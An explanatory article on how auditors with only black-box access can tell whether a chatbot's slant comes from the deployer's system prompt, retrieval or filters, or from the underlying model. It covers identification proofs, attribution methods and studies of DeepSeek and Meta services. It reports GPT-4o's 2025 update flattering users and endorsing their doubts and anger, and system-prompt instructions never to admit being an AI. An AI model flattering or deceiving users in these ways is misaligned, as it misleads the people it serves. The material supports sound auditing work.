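# Telling deployer-imposed bias apart from model error in black-box AI outputs

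## What shapes a chatbot's answer, and who controls each part?

A chatbot is a service that answers typed questions with text from a large language model, a network trained on huge quantities of writing to produce text. In a commercial product, the model is one of several parts. The company that runs the service adds written instructions, often a search engine, and usually software that inspects questions and answers. Any of these parts can bias the answer or make it false. It is hard to tell which part is responsible, because most of the people who want to know (users, journalists, researchers, many regulators) have only black-box access. They can send questions and read answers, but they cannot see the model's internal numbers, the instructions or the code.

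Suppose a tenant asks the assistant on a property website whether rent control works. The reply has three paragraphs on how rent control shrinks the supply of housing and half a sentence on the case in favour. Four different causes could produce this same text. The network may have picked up the slant in training, from articles that lean the same way or from people who rated such answers highly. The website's owner may have added an instruction to "stay positive about property investment". The search step may have fetched five pages, four of them from landlords' associations. Or the network may have written a balanced draft, and a filter meant to stop the assistant giving legal advice cut the paragraph on protection from eviction.

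The underlying model is the network after all its training, without anything a service adds to it. The developer is the organisation that trained it, and the deployer is the organisation that runs the service the user talks to. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, whereas the property website is only a deployer.

### The route of a question

Many services check a question before they let the model answer it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the checks in Azure OpenAI, a cloud service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. Classifiers (models that sort text into categories) rate each question for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-level scale. If a rating is too high, the deployer's application receives an error instead of an answer. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a similar tool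 from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A deployer can list forbidden topics and write the message that users see when their question is blocked. The underlying model writes no part of that message, but users may well take it for the model's opinion.

The cloud company supplies the classifiers for these checks, and the deployer configures them. Microsoft, for example, lets customers configure the filters on questions and answers and attach a configuration to a particular deployment. Changing the settings doesn't require retraining the underlying model. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, so a deployer's filter can start behaving differently even if the deployer changed nothing.

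The company decides whether users can see a check at work. Anthropic says that when its checks block a request to its Claude Fable model, an Opus model may answer in the same conversation, with a notice to the user. Those checks also cover search results and files, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. But Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had also covertly limited the model's use for AI research, a policy it withdrew after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Under that policy, a researcher who got a poor answer had no obvious way to tell whether the cause was a deliberate limit or a weak model.

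The service also gives the model a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that comes before the user's first message and takes precedence over the user's requests. It can set a persona, a tone, or a list of subjects to avoid. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products and found that their average length rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025. In 34 of the 88, it found at least one instruction that worked against the user's interests, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. The sample came from public collections of leaked and published prompts, so the share across all products could be higher or lower.

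The deployer can rewrite its system prompt at any time. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that this takes a text edit, whereas changing the model takes retraining. The system prompt is therefore the easier way for a company to steer opinions. The worry that companies might use it this way motivates *Don't Change My View* (2025), which proposes monitoring chatbots for ideological shifts.

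Users rarely see the prompt. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that deployers have some good reasons to keep it secret, since secrecy makes the product harder to attack and protects design work from rivals. A company that publishes its prompt may publish only part of it. Anthropic's *System prompts* introduces pages that show one version of the core prompt for current models, which some chats use when web search is off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used when search is on.

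If a question calls for current information, the service may fetch documents and give them to the model along with the question. This step is called retrieval, and more parties influence it than any other. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes the process. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more search queries, sends them to outside search companies, reviews the results and may then send narrower queries. The rewriting can draw on saved memories and the user's rough location. For example, if a user once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, asking for nearby restaurants may trigger a search for vegan restaurants in that city. ChatGPT then ranks the results. OpenAI thus controls the rewriting and ranking, the search companies control their own results, and website owners control what their pages say and whether OpenAI's crawler may read them. Any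 of those pages can change overnight. Users can see more of retrieval than of the other steps, because the answer may include citations they can open.

The service may also supply personal material. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Two people who type the same question may therefore be sending the model quite different input.

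Then the underlying model writes the answer. Its habits come from initial training on text and from post-training, the later training that shapes how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training process. The model first trains on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then answers practice questions, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The developer controls all of this, and a deployer that only rents the model has no say in it. Model updates are less frequent than prompt edits. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. Users may know little about such updates. OpenAI conceded that it had not proactively announced its April 2025 update and that its release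 notes had contained too little information.

That update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger, and the repair shows how much faster a system prompt can be changed than a model. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had decided the behavior needed fixing, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours even though they already had it. Training a corrected model would have taken longer.

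Finally, a filter may check the answer. On Azure, if the filter flags the answer, an application that requests the whole text at once normally gets no text, while one that receives it piece by piece gets the beginning before the text stops. Either way, a label in the data records that the filter acted. Microsoft leaves the handling of this to the application, so the user may see an apology, a fragment or a new attempt. The AWS tool can also mask parts of the answer or replace it with the deployer's prepared message. If Azure's filter fails to run in time, the answer goes out unfiltered, so the same question can get a filtered answer one minute and an unfiltered one the next. The deployer controls this filter in the same way as the check on questions, and can change it just as quickly.

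### Prompts in layers

A system prompt often has several authors. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar et al., 2025) describes a supply chain of instructions in which the developer writes the base instructions, the deployer adds its own, and the user's question comes last. In the paper's example, the developer asks for a helpful assistant and the deployer asks for healthy recipes. A user who types "What should I cook?" then gets a salad recipe without knowing about the deployer's instruction.

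OpenAI's version of the ranking appears in its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can supply, then the "developer's" instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds on its models, who is usually a deployer in the sense given earlier. In a later explanation, OpenAI describes this system as a small set of hard rules with a larger set of defaults beneath. A deployer changes the service's behaviour when it switches off a default, just as it does when it adds an instruction.

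The people who write a chatbot's instructions don't always know what others have added. OpenAI may insert system messages into a customer's conversations, and it says the customer may not be aware of them. ChatGPT also lets outsiders build "custom GPTs", variants with their own instructions. In a chat with one of these, OpenAI has trained the model and runs the service, an outsider has written part of the prompt, and the user may have added custom instructions. OpenAI also trains its models to follow the *Model Spec*, so some of what works like an instruction, including part of how instructions are ranked, is in the underlying model rather than in text.

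An organisation that notices a bias in its own product may therefore be unable to trace it. Neumann and colleagues, who found that moving a detail about the user into the system prompt can by itself change the answers, note that the cause could be the organisation's own text, text from earlier in the chain, or a combination of the two. A combination is especially hard to trace because each instruction can look harmless on its own. Suppose the developer's layer requires short answers on mobile phones, and the property website's layer requires the assistant always to mention the benefits of owning a home. On a phone, the assistant then keeps the benefits and leaves out the drawbacks.

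### Which component, and did anyone mean it?

Deployer-imposed bias is a systematic slant that comes from something the deployer added or configured, such as a prompt, a search setup or a filter. A slant is systematic if it recurs across many questions or wordings, so one odd reply is not enough to establish it. Trained-in bias is a systematic slant in the underlying model, and every service built on the model inherits it unless something in the service counteracts it. Model error is a false or skewed answer that the underlying model produces without anyone having chosen it.

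Trained-in bias and model error overlap. A model that plays down heart disease in women because its training texts did shows both. A one-off invented court case is an error without bias. A bias that the developer trained in on purpose is not a model error, even when the resulting answers are wrong.

None of these definitions makes "imposed" mean "deliberate". Which component produced a slant is one question, and whether anyone intended it is another. The answer to the first does not give the answer to the second, as some invented cases show:

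- A bank tells its assistant to keep replies brief and cheerful. Customers who ask about variable-rate loans stop hearing about the risk of rising payments. The prompt caused the slant, and nobody at the bank wanted it.
- A travel site removes a rival's hotels from the documents its assistant can search. The assistant never recommends them. Retrieval caused this slant, and the site meant it to.
- A developer hires people to rate answers, and most of them happen to live in large cities. The model comes to assume that everyone can take a train to work. The slant is in the model by accident.
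- Another developer rewards answers that present its government's side of a border dispute as settled fact. That slant is in the model too, by choice, and a small company that builds a homework helper on the model will pass it on without knowing.

Two explanations for GPT-4o's flattery came from OpenAI. Both described an accident, but they involved different components, so intent was easier to establish than the cause. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) records the first explanation. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and the old prompt, which a user had extracted, did include an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI mainly blamed training. It had made several changes that each looked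 beneficial alone, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together they had weakened the main signal that held flattery in check. The two explanations could both be true, since a prompt can aggravate a habit that came from training. The success of the Sunday-night prompt edit doesn't show which component was responsible, because a new instruction can also suppress such a habit.

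What a user should do next depends on which component is at fault. If it is the property website's prompt, the tenant may get a fairer answer from another service that uses the same model; if it is the model, the tenant probably needs a different one. An auditor has to send the finding to someone who can act on it, because the website cannot retrain a model it rents and the developer cannot ordinarily edit the website's prompt. A regulator must decide who is responsible for the fault, and intent can become relevant again in that decision. Lin and colleagues cite a tribunal that held a company responsible after its customer-service chatbot made up a refund policy. The error was apparently accidental, but the tribunal found that the company had not taken reasonable care over accuracy. They also cite a Shanghai court that sent two developers to prison for deliberately rewriting system prompts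 to get round the ethical limits on their companion app.

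## Why can the source of a bias not be read off the answers?

A tenant who asked the property website's assistant the rent-control question a thousand times could estimate quite precisely how often it sides with landlords, but couldn't tell from the answers whether the slant came from the underlying model, the system prompt, the search step or the filter. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of the same kind of data cannot show which one is correct.

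### Different services, identical answers

A short formula captures the route of a question. Write q for the question, S for the system prompt, R(q) for the documents that retrieval fetches, M for the underlying model and F for the filter:

answer = F(M(S, R(q), q))

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. By repeating the question, an outsider can learn only how likely each answer is. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) divides a service into eight parts, including three stages of training, counted separately, and software that alters the network's internal activity or choice of words while it runs.

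Camargo also proves that no one can tell from the outputs alone which part is responsible. A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next word. Suppose that after "Rent control mostly" the model gives "hurts" and "helps" 50% each, and the company running the service would prefer 80% and 20%. Software placed between the model and the final choice of word can multiply the first probability by 1.6 and the second by 0.4. The same method can produce any target probabilities by multiplying each word's probability by the target probability divided by the model's own, as long as the model gives some probability to every word the target uses. A rival company could get the same 80% and 20% by training a model to give those probabilities itself. Users could not tell the two services apart by asking questions, although one slant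 comes from the deployer's software and the other from the model.

The proof covers software that adjusts probabilities, and Camargo only suggests that prompts and retrieval create the same ambiguity. The argument for prompts relies on imitation. Someone could copy a model M that has a slanted system prompt S, then train the copy M′ without the prompt until its answers match those of the prompted original. If the match is perfect, M′(q) = M(S, q) for every question q. The property website could then run either the original with the prompt or the copy without it. The bias would be deployer-imposed in the first case and trained into the model in the second, but the tenant would get the same answers from both.

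Researchers already train models this way, mostly to avoid processing a long prompt with every question, and call it context distillation. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the unprompted copy write an answer, then computed how probable each word would have been for the prompted original. Training narrowed the gap between the copy's probabilities and the original's. A prompt written for medical questions raised one Llama model's accuracy from 68.4% to 72.2%, and the trained copy scored 76.7% without any prompt.

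That result also shows that the copy was not exact, since it did better than the original. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which the copy must reproduce the prompt's effect, not just reach a similar average score. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) partly meets this standard in theory, proving that changed weights can exactly reproduce a context's effect on one block of a network for one given word. But the required change differs from word to word, as *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) points out, so a single permanent change is only a best approximation.

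In practice, a prompted model and its imitator will probably differ slightly. The difference helps an auditor who can compare the two, but not the tenant, who has only one endpoint and can't tell whether its answers come from the original or the copy.

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports identifying the underlying model with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. Its method for fingerprinting system prompts it had never encountered scored 0.768 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.94 with 50 conversations to work from. These results don't contradict the proof, because the tested services weren't built to imitate one another. Even with such methods, an auditor may establish that the property website runs a certain model, and that its prompt resembles another site's, without learning whether the model or the prompt makes the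 assistant favour landlords.

### What can break the tie

To get further, the auditor needs a comparison in which one part changes while the rest stay the same, or else a look inside. There are four main ways to get one:

- The auditor can find a second deployment. If another company's assistant uses the same model and gives balanced answers about rent control, something in the property website's own setup probably matters. The inference fails if the two companies run different versions of the model.
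- The auditor can watch for a change over time. A slant that appears overnight, with the model unchanged, must come from something else. But companies often change several things together, as OpenAI did when it repaired GPT-4o's flattery. Anyone who compared the answers from before and after saw the effects of the new prompt and the restored model at once.
- The auditor can switch a component off. If the slant disappears when web search is off, retrieval is the obvious suspect. It isn't the only one, because a service may use a different system prompt when search is off, as Anthropic's does.
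- The auditor can get inside access. Someone who can read the prompt and run the model with and without it can measure the prompt's effect directly. Short of that, Camargo suggests attestation, a cryptographic check on which software is actually running.

Scoring the answers more carefully does not reveal the source of a bias. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) argues that even an unbiased automated judge, grading a chatbot's answers to a sound set of questions, can't establish which deployment it is grading.

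### When the prompt and the model act together

Even people with inside access can't always divide the blame cleanly between the model and the deployer, because a prompt may affect one model much more than another. Here are invented bias scores (higher means more biased) for two models, each under a neutral prompt and a deployer's prompt.

| | Neutral prompt | Deployer's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 |
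| Model B | 12 | 14 |

Suppose the company ran model B with the neutral prompt, then switched to model A and added its own prompt on the same day. The score rose by 18, from 12 to 30. How much of the rise is due to the prompt?

Two auditors can correctly calculate different effects for the prompt and the model if they change them in a different order. One auditor changes the prompt first, which raises the score from 12 to 14, and then the model, which raises it to 30. This attributes 2 points to the prompt and 16 to the model. The other changes the model first, which lowers the score from 12 to 10, and then the prompt, which raises it to 30. This attributes 20 points to the prompt and minus 2 to the model.

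Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) address the same difficulty in credit scoring in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*. A person's score may jump because the person became richer, because the lender installed a new scoring model, or both. They calculate each cause's contribution when the causes are changed in every possible order, then take the average, which is called the Shapley value in game theory. Here the prompt gets (2 + 20) / 2 = 11 and the model gets (16 − 2) / 2 = 7. The shares add up to 18, and a component that did not change would always get zero.

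The average is a fair way to split a total, but nothing the company could do would change the score by 11. If it removes its prompt and keeps model A, the score falls by 20. If it keeps the prompt and goes back to model B, the score falls by 16. These figures are more useful than 11 and 7 for deciding what to fix. They add up to twice the original rise because either step alone breaks up the harmful combination. That combination explains the whole rise. Starting from model B with the neutral prompt, changing only the prompt adds 2 and changing only the model subtracts 2, so the separate effects cancel out.

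Testing only under the neutral prompt would also mislead, because model A would appear slightly less biased than model B even though A is far more biased in the service people use.

*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the same averaging for longer lists of causes, but the work grows quickly as components are added. If the prompt, retrieval setup, model and filter have all changed, the averaging covers 24 possible orders and requires measuring 16 combinations of old and new components. An outsider with one endpoint can measure only one of these combinations.

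### How far do prompts move answers?

How much these difficulties matter in practice depends on how strongly real models respond to their prompts. In the study cited earlier, Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models, one large and one small from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist" or "Christian". In one condition, they put the description in the system prompt, as a statement about who the model was talking to. In another, they put it in the user's message, as a statement beginning "I am". The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored the texts for negative tone from 0 to 1.

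For each group, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across all audiences, then averaged the gaps. Putting the identity in the system prompt widened the average gap by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o mini, the change was almost zero (−0.003). When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the same identity was in the user's message, the model described centrists as people who draw ideas from both left and right.

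The study also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, putting information in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than putting it in the user's message.

Some of this gap may come from wording rather than position, because the system-prompt version also included an instruction to answer in a way "true to the nature of this identity", and the user version did not. Still, the experiment shows that a short, apparently helpful instruction can change how a model describes whole groups of people, and that the size of the change varies a great deal between models.

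A deployer may change the values a model expresses without writing any instruction about people or politics. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had five models choose between the same pairs of options while performing different kinds of task, such as writing a news article or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million choices, the models' expressed preferences and values shifted substantially with the task. A company that sets up a model as a news writer may therefore cause such a shift unintentionally.

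*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects of prompts. The study gave seven commercial models a questionnaire of 70 political statements, first with no persona and then with each of twelve personas in the system prompt. The personas ranged from moderate to extreme in four directions: economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian. Each was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words stating the model's beliefs. Ten runs of each combination produced 63,700 responses. The persona explained about 88% of the variance in scores on the economic scale and 93% on the scale from tradition to progress, while the choice of model explained 2.5% and 0.7%.

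*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the reverse. It reports that model identity explained over 90% of the variance. On the economic scale of one questionnaire, the model accounted for 98.1% and the prompt for 0.4%. The audit covered 26 models, but they all answered under a single prompt, ten times each. The comparison of models with prompts used only seven models and ten near-synonymous prompts, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What do you think about the following proposition".

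The two results are compatible. Bućan and colleagues explain that they held the wording fixed and varied the persona, whereas the other team held the persona fixed and varied the wording. The choice of what to vary can greatly change the share of the variance that is due to the model. For example, suppose two models differ by 10 points under any prompt, and an experimenter tries two prompts on each. If changing the prompt moves both models by 1 point, the model's share of the variance is 10² / (10² + 1²), or 99%. If it moves both by 50 points, the share is 10² / (10² + 50²), or about 4%, even though the models still differ by 10 points.

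Bućan and colleagues concede that the large share for personas is "partly by construction", since they chose personas to span the political range. They say the small share for models is a real finding, because a model whose answers did not shift would have raised it. They are right that none of the seven models was rigid, but more extreme personas increase the total scatter, which by itself shrinks the models' share. An auditor cannot use either percentage to work out how much of the property website's slant comes from its prompt, because an instruction to be positive about property investment influences answers much more than a synonym does and much less than a page of revolutionary doctrine.

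Two further results from the persona study matter more for attribution. First, differences in how models responded to the same persona explained another 8.4% of the variance on the economic scale and 5.1% on the other, several times as much as the models' own differences. The invented scores for models A and B therefore exaggerate a real effect. Second, the models responded most differently to the milder personas. The pattern of which answers shifted correlated between models at only 0.34 to 0.46 under moderate personas, compared with 0.66 to 0.81 under the most extreme ones. Since commercial prompts are mostly mild, a prompt's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

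*Political Plasticity* (2026) told models in the system prompt to answer as a left-wing or right-wing person, then compared their yes-or-no answers to political questions. Most models, including GPT-4.1, barely changed their answers. The clear exceptions were Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. Adding the left-wing or right-wing position on nine topics, such as gun control and immigration, did not make much difference. Putting four politically slanted example questions, with their answers, in the user's message did shift the models' answers.

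Several differences between this study and the persona study could explain why their results disagree. Many of the models whose answers barely shifted were small. Yes-or-no answers also cannot show a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree", which the persona study's five-point scale could. The GPT-5 family shifted in both studies, which suggests that the choice of model accounts for part of the disagreement. An auditor who finds a slanted instruction in a system prompt cannot conclude from this alone that it caused the slant in the answers, because the model may have been ignoring it.

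### Why one answer proves little

All of these comparisons assume that the auditor has a real difference to explain. Because models choose words partly at random, two identical services will often give different answers. Suppose half of each service's answers favour landlords and half favour tenants. If an auditor asks each service once, the two answers will favour opposite sides half the time. Screenshots of those answers, posted side by side, would seem to show that one company had slanted its chatbot.

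Repetition reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 100 answers from each of these services, chance alone will still produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. With about 1,000 answers from each, that figure falls to between 4 and 5 points. A significance test does this kind of calculation on real data. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) asked language models survey questions about described people, sampled 200 responses, and tested the effects for significance to avoid reading too much into averages. Post-trained models gave fairly steady answers, which varied less than those of human respondents. Models without post-training varied more and gave far more invalid answers.

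The number of repeats needed therefore depends on the model. When Sakhawat and colleagues ran the same questionnaire ten times under one prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet got the same economic score every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −6.5 on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), with a standard deviation of 0.7, and GPT-5 mini averaged −5.9, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the scores are normally distributed, a single run of each would rank Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini in the wrong order about one time in four.

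Experimenters can avoid most of this noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero, as Neumann and colleagues did. The model then nearly always picks the most likely next word. This makes results easier to reproduce but removes the variety that users of a normal service see. If a prompt raises the share of landlord-friendly answers from 55% to 90%, the change could be invisible at temperature zero, because the most likely answer is landlord-friendly in both cases.

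Repeating one question a thousand times also shows only how the service answers that question, so the auditor has to vary the questions and reverse some of them. When *Political Plasticity* reversed its questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted more than before, but in the opposite direction from what the prompt called for. The paper suggests that models are less guarded when a question doesn't directly probe for liberal views. A simpler possibility is that some of the prompts made the models say "yes" more often. An auditor who asked the questions only one way round would mistake that for a political shift.

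## What does comparing the same model on different services show?

A second deployment of the same model is often the easiest comparison to find, because many companies rent out the same models. An auditor can put the same questions to systems that differ in a known way and compare the answers, which software engineers call differential testing. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) turned this into a statistical procedure and applied it to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and to the chatbot that Meta builds on its Llama 4 model. DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download these models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so other companies can run the models too.

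In both cases, the maker's own service gave unusual answers on a subject that matters to the maker, and another company's copy of the model did not. The makers' services may add the slant, but this comparison doesn't show that the underlying models are free of it. For DeepSeek, other evidence suggests that the model itself is slanted, whether or not the service adds more.

### How the test works

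The auditor chooses a target system, a topic on which it may be slanted, and a set of baseline systems to compare it with. The baselines should come from different companies and have different designs. The auditor doesn't have to assume that they are unbiased, because they only show which answers are usual. The method can confirm a suspected slant but does not search for unsuspected ones.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested eight systems: R1 on DeepSeek's own service, R1 on Amazon's cloud, Meta's chatbot, the open Llama 4 Maverick, and one model each from Anthropic, Cohere, AI21 and Mistral. They used GPT-4o to generate open-ended questions meant to provoke evasive or slanted answers. Each system answered each question once.

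They scored the answers in two ways. One score uses an embedding model, software that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score for system j is its average distance from the others:

D(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ dist(e(i, j), e(i, k)), with k ≠ j

N is the number of questions, and i stands for each question in turn. K is the number of systems, here eight, and k stands for each of the seven systems other than j. The vectors for system j's and system k's answers to question i are e(i, j) and e(i, k). The cosine distance, dist, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way. Each Σ is a sum, first over the other systems and then over the questions. The size of D is useful only for comparing systems.

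For the other score, a language model acts as judge and rates each answer, in the most detailed version from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (outright refusal or censorship). The target's score is:

J(T) = medianᵢ [s(i, T) − medianₖ s(i, k)], with k ≠ T

T is the target system, and s(i, T) is the judge's rating of its answer to question i. The inner median is the middle rating among the other seven systems on that question, and the outer median is the middle of the resulting differences across all questions. Suppose the target gets a 9 and the others get 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9. The middle rating is 2, so the target deviates by 7 on that question. Arbabi and Kerschbaum use medians because the steps on such a scale need not be equal, so a move from 2 to 3 may be a smaller change than one from 8 to 9.

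The significance test for the distances is a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter of the individual scores, without assuming that both groups scatter equally. The test for the judge's ratings is a bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random 20,000 times, with repeats allowed, and each time recalculates the gap between the target's median deviation and the baselines'. If the gap almost never disappears, it probably doesn't depend on a few odd questions.

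### DeepSeek and Meta on two services each

The study asked 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, 100 about subjects sensitive in the United States, and 50 about Meta. These are the average distances for the four systems that matter most here:

| | China | United States | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's service | 0.0561 | 0.0296 | 0.0340 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Amazon | 0.0286 | 0.0274 | 0.0298 |
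| Meta's chatbot | 0.0287 | 0.0330 | 0.0520 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Amazon | 0.0259 | 0.0253 | 0.0303 |

On China, R1 on DeepSeek's service was about two and a half times as far from the other systems as they typically were from one another (t = 14.87, p = 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸). Its median deviation on the ten-point scale was 6 when judged by GPT-5.2 and 7 when judged by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 0 for the baselines. R1 on Amazon had almost the same distance score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither judge rated it as unusual. On American subjects, neither version of R1 deviated significantly.

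Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta (t = 7.34, p = 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰), with a median deviation 2.75 or 2.5 points above the baselines', depending on the judge. Llama 4 Maverick did not stand out. DeepSeek's service also gave unusual answers to questions about censorship by Meta, although these did not concern China. The subject of censorship may have been enough to change its answers.

The extremely small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence somewhat, because the tests treat the questions as independent. The China set consists of ten categories, and answers within a category probably resemble one another. Even so, a gap as large as DeepSeek's would almost certainly remain statistically significant in a test that accounted for this.

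Style also easily skews the distance score. On American subjects, the score flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot as significantly different, but the judges found nothing unusual about either. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore recommend screening with the distance score first, then confirming with the judges.

To check that the scores respond to a slant of known size, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's service and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with DeepSeek's share set at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The deviation on China questions rose with DeepSeek's share and was detectable after one pass through the training data.

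So the method is sensitive, but in this experiment the slant was in the weights, and the scores rose as they had for a hosted service. The study's target, "proprietary alignment", covers anything a provider does in training or deployment, so its positive results don't distinguish trained-in from deployer-imposed bias without the comparison between hosts.

### Difference in differences

Two hosts can differ for dull reasons. One may ask for shorter answers or a chattier tone, which would make its answers unusual on every subject. A control topic helps to remove such differences. Here are invented slant scores for one model on two hosts:

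| | Sensitive topic | Control topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official host | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Other host | 15 | 11 | 4 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is (40 − 12) − (15 − 11) = 24. Subtracting the control scores removes anything that affects a host's answers equally on both topics. Subtracting the other host's difference removes the model's own effect on sensitive questions, since both hosts run the same model.

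The same calculation works on Arbabi and Kerschbaum's distances. With American subjects as the control, DeepSeek's result is (0.0561 − 0.0296) − (0.0286 − 0.0274) = 0.0253, nearly as large as the Amazon version's distance score on China. For Meta it is (0.0520 − 0.0330) − (0.0303 − 0.0253) = 0.0140. Comparing Meta's chatbot directly with Llama 4 Maverick on questions about Meta would give 0.0217, so about a third of that gap is not specific to Meta.

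The 24 reflects the combined effect of every difference between the two hosts that affects sensitive questions more than control questions. The official host may have a system prompt about politics, or a filter that reacts to certain names. One host may search the web while the other doesn't. They may also run different versions of the model under the same name, or one may have compressed its copy to save memory. Auditors can test statistically whether two hosts run the same weights, but they can't assume it from a shared name. This matters especially for Meta, whose chatbot may use a version of Llama 4 with different post-training from the one Meta released.

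The gap of 24 also doesn't show which host is responsible for it. The official host may add a slant, or the other host may suppress one. To find out, the auditor also needs to test the downloaded weights without either host's additions. Suppose the weights score 16 on the sensitive topic and 12 on the control, a difference of 4. Then the official host adds 24 and the other host adds nothing. If the weights instead score 38 and 12, a difference of 26, the official host adds only 2 and the other host removes 22. Each host's scores are the same in both cases, but the deployer imposes the slant in the first, while training produces almost all of it in the second.

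### Shared slants and hosts' own additions

If all eight systems leave out the same fact, none of them deviates from the rest. Arbabi and Kerschbaum note that their baselines are mostly Western and that Eastern ones could have produced different results. They suggest treating each baseline as the target in turn, which reveals any single baseline that differs from the rest, but they concede that this cannot reveal a slant shared by the whole group. The problem is smaller when comparing two hosts, because both scores use nearly the same baselines, so the baselines' shared slant largely cancels out.

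Additions by the second host are harder to handle because any host can make them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which used cloud services to test models on Taiwan's sovereignty, warns that such tests may not fully separate censorship in the weights from censorship by the host. Some hosts intervene openly. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its Kimi K3 model could answer. A host can also reduce a slant, deliberately or by accident, probably without an error message.

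### Censorship in DeepSeek's weights

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that R1 still censors answers about China when downloaded and run privately, which suggests that the Amazon result does not mean the model itself is free of censorship. They compiled 96 categories of sensitive subjects, partly from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions for each. R1 censored every answer in 66 of the categories and more than 90% of the answers in 86. Its lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

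Naseh and colleagues counted an answer as censored if it lacked R1's usual initial reasoning and was either a refusal or a stock statement praising China. Refusals were rare. In a larger collection of 10,030 censored prompts, 97.3% of the answers were stock statements. For example, R1's answer to a question about the background to Taiwan's independence movement was that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

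*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found further evidence by examining the internals of a DeepSeek-R1 model and a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both had a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) linked to agreement with the Chinese government, and a website's filter could not have put it there.

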